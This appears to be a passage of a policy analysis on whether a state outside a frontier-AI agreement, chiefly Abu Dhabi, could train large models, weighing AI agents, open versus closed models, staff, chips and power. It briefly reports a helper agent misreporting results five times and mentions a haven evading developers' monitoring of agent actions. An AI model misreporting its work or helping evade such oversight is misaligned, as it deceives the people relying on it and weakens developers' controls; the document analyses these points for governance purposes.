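Some of these weaknesses would matter less in a catch-up run. I find how the agents handled their budgets more worrying. Both Claude agents left more than half of their money unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two of the six days. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $3,000 pays for about 19 minutes on the 3,200 chips that trained K2-V2.

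### Which jobs have a quick check

Agents improve fastest at tasks that software can score, because they can practise them thousands of times through reinforcement learning. People can also use a mediocre agent for such tasks, since they can throw away whatever fails. The jobs in a training run differ a great deal in this respect (the times are rough judgements):

| Job | How to tell whether it worked | Time to find out |
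|---|---|---|
| Writing a routine for the chips | Same answers as before, but faster | Minutes |
| Restarting a stopped job | Training resumes at full speed | Minutes |
| Finding the cause of a repeatable crash | The crash stops after the fix | Minutes to hours |
| Finding a silent error | Wrong numbers stop appearing | Days, sometimes longer |
| Deciding whether to stop a run | Compare with the run that didn't happen | Never, for certain |

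Kernels are the routines that run directly on the chips. Few people write them well, so an agent that does would relieve a shortage. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so an agent's kernel could pass every test and still contain a bug like the torch.sum one in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run.

Ordinary software already handled most restarts at Meta and ByteDance, so agents are not essential for that task. They would help a newcomer more by adapting that software to its own machines. On the Korean cluster, where automatic restarts mostly failed, an agent reading the logs might have found out why sooner than a tired operator.

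Anthropic describes one case of an agent debugging a large cluster. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that triggered the crashes, reproduced them reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. This is the company's own account of a success, and the fault was convenient to debug because it caused a visible crash that Claude could reproduce at will. Most of the jobs must also have been far smaller than a frontier training run, since there were so many of them.

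OpenAI reports that its agents spend more of their effort on monitoring runs than they did in January, and its employees say the agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

The estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 assumed that they could ask OpenAI's other staff for help. An agent could now answer some of their questions. But OpenAI's agents presumably do this well partly because they can read the company's code and records, and a new organisation would have little code and few records.

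Silent errors would be harder for agents to handle. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues dropped ideas after one weak test. An agent that does this is badly suited to finding a chip that returns wrong numbers only with certain data, because it would test the chip once, see nothing wrong and move on. The agents were good at checking finished results, though. A helper agent invented or misreported something five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time.

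The closest evidence on whether AI agents could decide when a run should be stopped is a test of how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation, such as working out why a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

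An AI agent's advice is most useful to someone about to make a mistake. A haven's inexperienced staff would be in that position more often than Anthropic's, so they would gain more from asking, but they would also be worse at recognising when to ignore the answer. If an agent had recommended stopping at every false alarm in the GPT-4.5 run, following its advice would have been expensive. OpenAI still has people decide whether to scale up or pause.

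### Closed models and open ones

The strongest models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the model. A developer can therefore refuse a customer or withhold an ability from everyone. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If researchers at Princeton could not get the full version, a haven is unlikely to. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would presumably also bar members from renting agents to a haven.

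A haven could secretly buy access to AI agents through a company in another country. But an agent helping to run a training job would send its developer a steady stream of code and error logs, which would be hard to pass off as ordinary business. Developers can also check such work as it happens. On Anthropic's main internal platform, software examines every agent's action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, according to Mint. The software reviewed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A similar system could look for training work by customers, so the haven might lose its agents halfway through the run.

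An open-weight model avoids these problems because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own chips. Abu Dhabi already has its own, K2 Horizon. At two bytes each, its 375 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H200 chips. Ten such servers would use 80 chips, 2.5% of the number used to train K2-V2. A state that can train a large model would therefore need little extra hardware to run the agents.

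Open models are weaker than closed ones, by an amount that depends on the test. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index. The comparison uses ratings based on people's votes for the better of two answers. If the 3.3% is a difference in those ratings, the gap is about 50 points, and under the usual formula voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time.

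The gap looks wider on an index from Artificial Analysis that includes tests of multi-step work on a computer. In September 2026 the leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. The third-best open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 42, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored somewhere above that. This comparison is more relevant to a haven, which would want agents to finish long tasks rather than write pleasant answers.

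An open model can be useful even if it is weaker than the best closed one. Opus 4.8 completed the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues when Anthropic already had a stronger model. Once an open model matches Opus 4.8, any state can keep a copy permanently. If an agreement then stopped further releases, the agents available to a state outside the agreement would stay at that level unless the state could improve them itself.

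A haven with a good open model would also have to work out for itself some of what Anthropic's staff already know about using one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's acceleration, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions partly because the details might give others "a roadmap", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He may also have been protecting ordinary trade secrets.

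### How small the team could get

Even very fast agents shrink a team less than one might expect, because the jobs they can't do take as long as before. METR (2026) uses a formula for this in a note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times more productive the whole team becomes. β is the share of its time that it used to spend on coding, g is how much faster agents make the coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code can't make up for it at all, σ is zero and the formula becomes

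U = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

Suppose a catch-up team of 40 spends half its time on coding, and agents make that part ten times as fast. Output per person rises by a factor of 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8, so 22 people could do the work of 40. Even with infinitely fast coding, it would still take 20. These figures assume that extra coding can't substitute for other work, meaning an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero. If σ were 0.5, the tenfold speedup would let the team shrink to about 17, but zero is probably closer for a training run, because writing more code doesn't make up for failing to monitor the loss curve.

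Going through the jobs one at a time gives a similar answer. These reductions are guesses based on how quickly someone can check each kind of work:

| Job | Without agents | With good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and tests | 8 | 3 |
| Cluster operators | 10 | 5 |
| Data engineers | 10 | 6 |
| People with frontier experience | 12 | 10 |

The staff for tools and tests shrinks most, because a program's failure is usually obvious at once. Five operators are enough to keep one person on duty at all hours, with agents doing the work of the second person. Agents can write the code that filters the training text, but the effects of a bad decision about what to include may not show up for months, so the haven would still want people to make those decisions. Perhaps a third of the 12 experienced people adapt the training software. If agents do half of that work, the haven still needs ten, mostly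 to plan the run, watch it and decide what to do when something looks wrong.

The team shrinks from 40 people to 24, but most of the engineers the haven no longer needs are ones it could have trained or hired fairly easily. Experienced engineers are the hardest to recruit, and their share of the team rises from 30% to 42%.

Even a small saving could matter for a frontier-scale run. If the 88 experienced posts shrank in the same proportion, 73 would remain. By the earlier estimate, a threat of prosecution that deterred 70% of willing engineers would leave 84, too few for the 88 posts needed without agents but enough for the 73 needed with agents. The haven would still have to recruit 87% of those engineers, which would be difficult. The saving may also be smaller, because a frontier team does much more of the open-ended research at which the agents failed.

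The number of remaining posts could also fall if agents' judgement keeps improving as it did between Anthropic's two tests. A haven would benefit only if it could get those better agents, either because developers kept releasing strong open models or because it had learned to train its own.

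## Whether people, chips or power limit the Abu Dhabi AI campus

Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus that could eventually hold several hundred times as many chips as TII or MBZUAI has used to train any model. Even with AI agents, people still have to plan and monitor the training runs. The UAE has not said it would stay outside an agreement, and it depends so heavily on the United States that it might well join. But it is the small state most likely to have a great many chips but few engineers who have used them at that scale.

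### What is on the site

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned group of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi that could draw up to five gigawatts. Its first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. According to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026), G42 is building this cluster, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia is supplying the chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Who will own the chips doesn't seem to be public, but ownership would matter a good deal if the Americans had to leave.

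Only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a fifth of the project, are close to operating. By February 2026 the contractor had put up the building structures, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. The first AI chips had reached the country by May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August, Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported that Khazna Data Centers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, was installing equipment inside, and expected to hand them over to customers by the end of the year. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still listed them as expected in 2026 but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. Officials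 promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but the two buildings total only 200 megawatts.

The rest of the campus is still only planned, and the plan is changing. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the government will now probably replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Spreading the sites out limits what one missile can destroy, but large training runs work best when the chips are close together. OpenAI did train GPT-4.5 across several clusters, using the kind of engineers a haven would struggle to find.

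Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI on 2 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations. The emirate's government will turn regulations into a form that software can check, starting with food imports. The investment fund Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments, and G42's subsidiary Inception42 has a five-year deal to spread them through government, business and education. These agreements use computing for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. As reported, none of them covers training a model in the UAE or teaching local engineers to train one.

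OpenAI has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals* reports that the company has been asking Emirati funds to help anchor a $30 billion financing round.

### How many chips, and on what terms

The United States used to approve chips for G42 in fixed amounts. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that the company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Assuming each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity of the first two buildings. American companies with data centres in the UAE needed their own licences.

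A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 replaced fixed chip amounts with a list of approved buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no limit on the number of chips. Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI, can buy without a licence. Other buyers in the country, including state-owned companies and government contractors, still need approval. The list doesn't name TII or MBZUAI, and it isn't obvious that either would count as a government agency.

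G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless American officials decide otherwise. If G42 has not become a US company by then, it has to apply to keep its status. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that Emirati officials plan for American investors to own most of G42. In that case, if the United States joined an agreement that the UAE stayed out of, American law would bind the UAE's main AI company, and the Emirati government might have to seize the chips to use them.

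The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters. It has promised to match its spending with investment in American AI data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) repeats that commitment. The July rule came after the UAE had fought alongside the United States against Iran. On these terms the UAE can buy as many chips as it can pay for while it remains a close ally, but it could hardly expect to keep that access if it rejected an agreement that Washington had signed.

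Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which has its own Arabic model, ALLaM. For very large clusters, though, it also combines state money and land with American chips and an American developer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance of 35,000 chips, and Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom. The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain did not gain the same freedom to buy chips.

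### Where the electricity comes from

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in The National. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is

173,000 gigawatt-hours / 8,760 hours ≈ 19.7 gigawatts

on average. The first 200 megawatts would add 1% to this, which the existing grid can almost certainly supply. The full gigawatt would add 5%, and a five-gigawatt campus a quarter.

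The UAE is also building power stations. Two state-backed companies are spending $6.1 billion on 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which should deliver one gigawatt day and night from 2027. A one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, costing $980 million, will serve data centres specifically. If the solar project's output also went to the campus, the two projects would supply two gigawatts, which is twice what Stargate UAE would need but only two-fifths of what the whole campus would need.

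Gulf News' *ADNOC teams up with OpenAI and G42 to redefine energy innovation* (2026) reports that Altman named energy when an interviewer in Abu Dhabi asked him for the biggest challenge. He was speaking at an oil and gas conference, and OpenAI also builds in the United States, where a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. Electricity is therefore less likely to delay the first gigawatt there than in the United States, although a dispersed campus would need a separate connection, backup supply and cooling system at every site.

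### Two hundred salaries beside one gigawatt

Suppose the UAE wanted 200 specialists, slightly more than the estimate for Google's pretraining team, and paid each of them $5 million a year. That is an assumed figure, about nine times what top engineers at big technology companies average. The bill would be

200 × $5 million = $1 billion a year

Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion for one gigawatt. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives the same figure for all five gigawatts, or only $6 billion per gigawatt, which can't include the chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt supplies 500,000 chips, which would cost $20 billion at an assumed $40,000 each, excluding buildings. Reuters' figure of $30 billion per gigawatt is much more plausible, and may still be too low.

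The table spreads that cost over five years and assumes electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| | 200 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips, per year | $1.2 billion | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| Electricity, per year | $0.09 billion | $0.44 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 200 specialists, per year | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

For the two buildings nearing completion, the specialists would cost almost as much as the hardware. At one gigawatt, they would cost a sixth as much as the hardware, but still more than twice as much as the electricity. A government that had paid for a gigawatt of capacity would be foolish to leave it idle to save on salaries.

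These sums show what the UAE could offer, not how many engineers would accept. In late October, ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' travel to the Abu Dhabi conference where Altman spoke, citing security. That trip would have lasted only days, whereas an engineer would be moving her family to the UAE to work at a site that Iran has published a map of. Reuters reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, and in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities in the region could become targets if the war resumed.

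ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, told the conference that "talent stayed" in the UAE under pressure. Gulf News reports no figures from him on this. It does report 2,260 exhibiting companies, which suggests that many people were still willing to visit, but few of them can have been distributed-training engineers.

Higher pay is more likely to sway someone choosing between two otherwise similar jobs than someone who fears arrest in their home country or whose husband refuses to move. The most sought-after researchers have had offers of $20 million a year, so $5 million would not tempt them. Paying 200 people $20 million each would cost $4 billion a year, two-thirds of the yearly hardware cost of a gigawatt. The UAE could find the money, but someone who has already earned $20 million can easily turn down the offer.

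### The argument over talent and computing power

Spring Fu, who runs MBZUAI's Academy, thinks people are the harder constraint. "Compute can be bought or built," she told Khaleej Times, but an investment sits idle without people who can use it. She says that besides elite researchers, a country needs engineers to put AI to work in ordinary organisations and officials who know where not to use it. Her programme took twelve Emirati leaders to Singapore for five days to study AI policy. Much of what she describes is therefore the ability to use AI, which a country can have without being able to train a frontier model.

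The UAE's recent history counts a little against her claim that chips come faster, because getting permission to buy them took the country about as long as building a modest team. Emirati officials began pressing Washington for more chips in the last two years of the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025, and G42 could not buy freely until July 2026. In much the same period, MBZUAI went from relying on Cerebras's engineers for Jais to running K2-V2 mostly by itself.

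Earlier evidence from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supports Fu. *The Main Resource Is the Human*, its 2023 survey of more than 400 AI researchers, found that they tended to see talent as a tighter constraint than computing power. But a general survey of AI researchers reaches few who train frontier models, and the largest training runs have grown many times over since then.

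Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the case for computing power, concluding that developers with a tenth as much as their rivals probably can't make up the difference. Good researchers help, but the richer developers have them too. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and they can run more of the experiments that lead to better methods.

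Copying also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a copier still needs time to train its own version, while the leader moves on and copies useful ideas back. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's answers, as MBZUAI did for K2-V2, saves the most computation. It might cut the amount needed several times over, though probably not tenfold. This estimate is based on patchy evidence, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would close the gap.

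Epoch AI's comparison applies to Abu Dhabi less directly than it seems to, because it set companies with good staff and too few chips against richer ones. Abu Dhabi may soon have the opposite problem, enough chips but too few good staff. At a full gigawatt, the campus would hold as many chips as OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and newer ones, so the question is whether chips can make up for missing staff. The nearest example of a developer succeeding through heavy spending is xAI with Grok 4, but xAI had hired a strong team first. The richer companies in Epoch AI's comparison also keep improving, whereas if an agreement had stopped frontier training in its member states, a haven with a tenth of their chips would be trying to catch up with developers that were no longer advancing.

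It would need better methods of its own to reach that target, and these take surprisingly little hardware to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the resources behind each from the original papers. Researchers with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, though engineers may still need many chips to test such improvements. Developing ZeRO, the memory-sharing technique the Falcon team used, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

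Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that an idea holds at full size, and any inventions the closed developers kept secret. The requirements are also rising. On his trend, a typical improvement in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, still a small fraction of what two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold. The UAE would therefore have enough chips for this research, but it would need people who knew which experiments to run.

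### Three situations

Take the first 200 megawatts as finished and full. At 2 kilowatts each, that is 100,000 chips. Suppose each does 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times what Meta got from an H100. In nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI thinks makes sense, they could do

100,000 × 10^15 × (2.4 × 10^7 seconds) = 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP

which is about what the trend suggests for the world's largest run in the summer of 2026. For the catch-up run, take GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would occupy 5,000 of the chips for seven weeks.

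| Situation | What limits a catch-up run | What limits a frontier-scale run |
|---|---|---|
| American partners stay | Nothing at GPT-4's size; people for much larger runs | Power, and finished buildings to use it in |
| Agreement in force, foreign staff gone, chips still there | People | People |
| Several years without new chips | People, mainly researchers | Chips |

MBZUAI could do a catch-up run at any time as long as the American partners stay. Nine months of training on the 3,200 chips it used for K2-V2 would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4's training took. A run ten times larger would require people who have kept tens of thousands of chips working on one job, and MBZUAI's Sunnyvale laboratory could try to hire them.

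Only OpenAI could carry out a frontier-scale run at the campus. It has the team, and since July it has been free to import the chips, so the size of the run depends on how many buildings have power. The first two could do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, a third of the estimated record. However, OpenAI may not want to train its best model there. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE hadn't necessarily shown it could keep a data centre secure. If the UAE wanted to carry out such a run with its own staff, it would still be short of people.

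Suppose an agreement takes effect, the UAE stays out, and the United States and France call their people home. OpenAI's and Oracle's operators leave, perhaps after wiping the software that runs the cluster, and Nvidia stops providing technical help. The remaining team consists of Emiratis, people from other states outside the agreement, and anyone willing to defy their government. Electricity is not a problem, because the buildings need only 1% of the country's supply.

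Assume this team can keep 8,000 chips working on one job, about twice as many as Falcon 180B used. Then the longest sensible run is

8,000 × 10^15 × (2.4 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

or about a twelfth of what the full cluster could do. Another 50,000 chips would not raise that number, but a dozen of the right engineers might. The idle chips would still be useful as spares and for experiments.

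The same run would be nine times the size of GPT-4's, so the shortage of people would limit a catch-up run but not prevent it. Even a team that could manage only 1,000 of these chips would reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in nine months. The UAE would have to lose almost all of its staff before it could no longer match the computation used to train GPT-4. So small a team would be enough largely because chips have improved. In 2023, a run of that size would have needed about 8,000 of the A100s that TII rented, and far more skill to keep them working.

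In the third situation the UAE goes five years without new chips. In the Llama 3 run, chips and their memory failed at a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. If the UAE lost that share for good every year, which is pessimistic because many such chips work again after a restart, it would have

100,000 × 0.91^5 ≈ 62,000

left. By then it could also have trained local engineers on a series of larger and larger runs, as DeepSeek did. If they had learned to use all 62,000, a nine-month run would come to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and chips would be the constraint.

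How much that mattered would depend on whether other states had continued frontier training. If none had, the record would still be around 2.5 × 10^27, and the UAE could match it with a training run of about 15 months. Epoch AI's argument against runs that long depends on better chips arriving, which would not happen in this case. But if a large state outside the agreement had continued at the old pace, the record would have risen 25-fold in the first two years, and Epoch AI's doubts about making up a tenfold gap would fully apply.

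A catch-up run five years after the agreement began would have to match the best model that existed at the start, which is a harder target than GPT-4. Suppose that model took 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train and the UAE's engineers could still use only 8,000 chips at once. With no improvement in methods, the run would take ten years. If the UAE's researchers had halved the computation needed each year, which is slower than the recent threefold yearly saving, it would take about four months.
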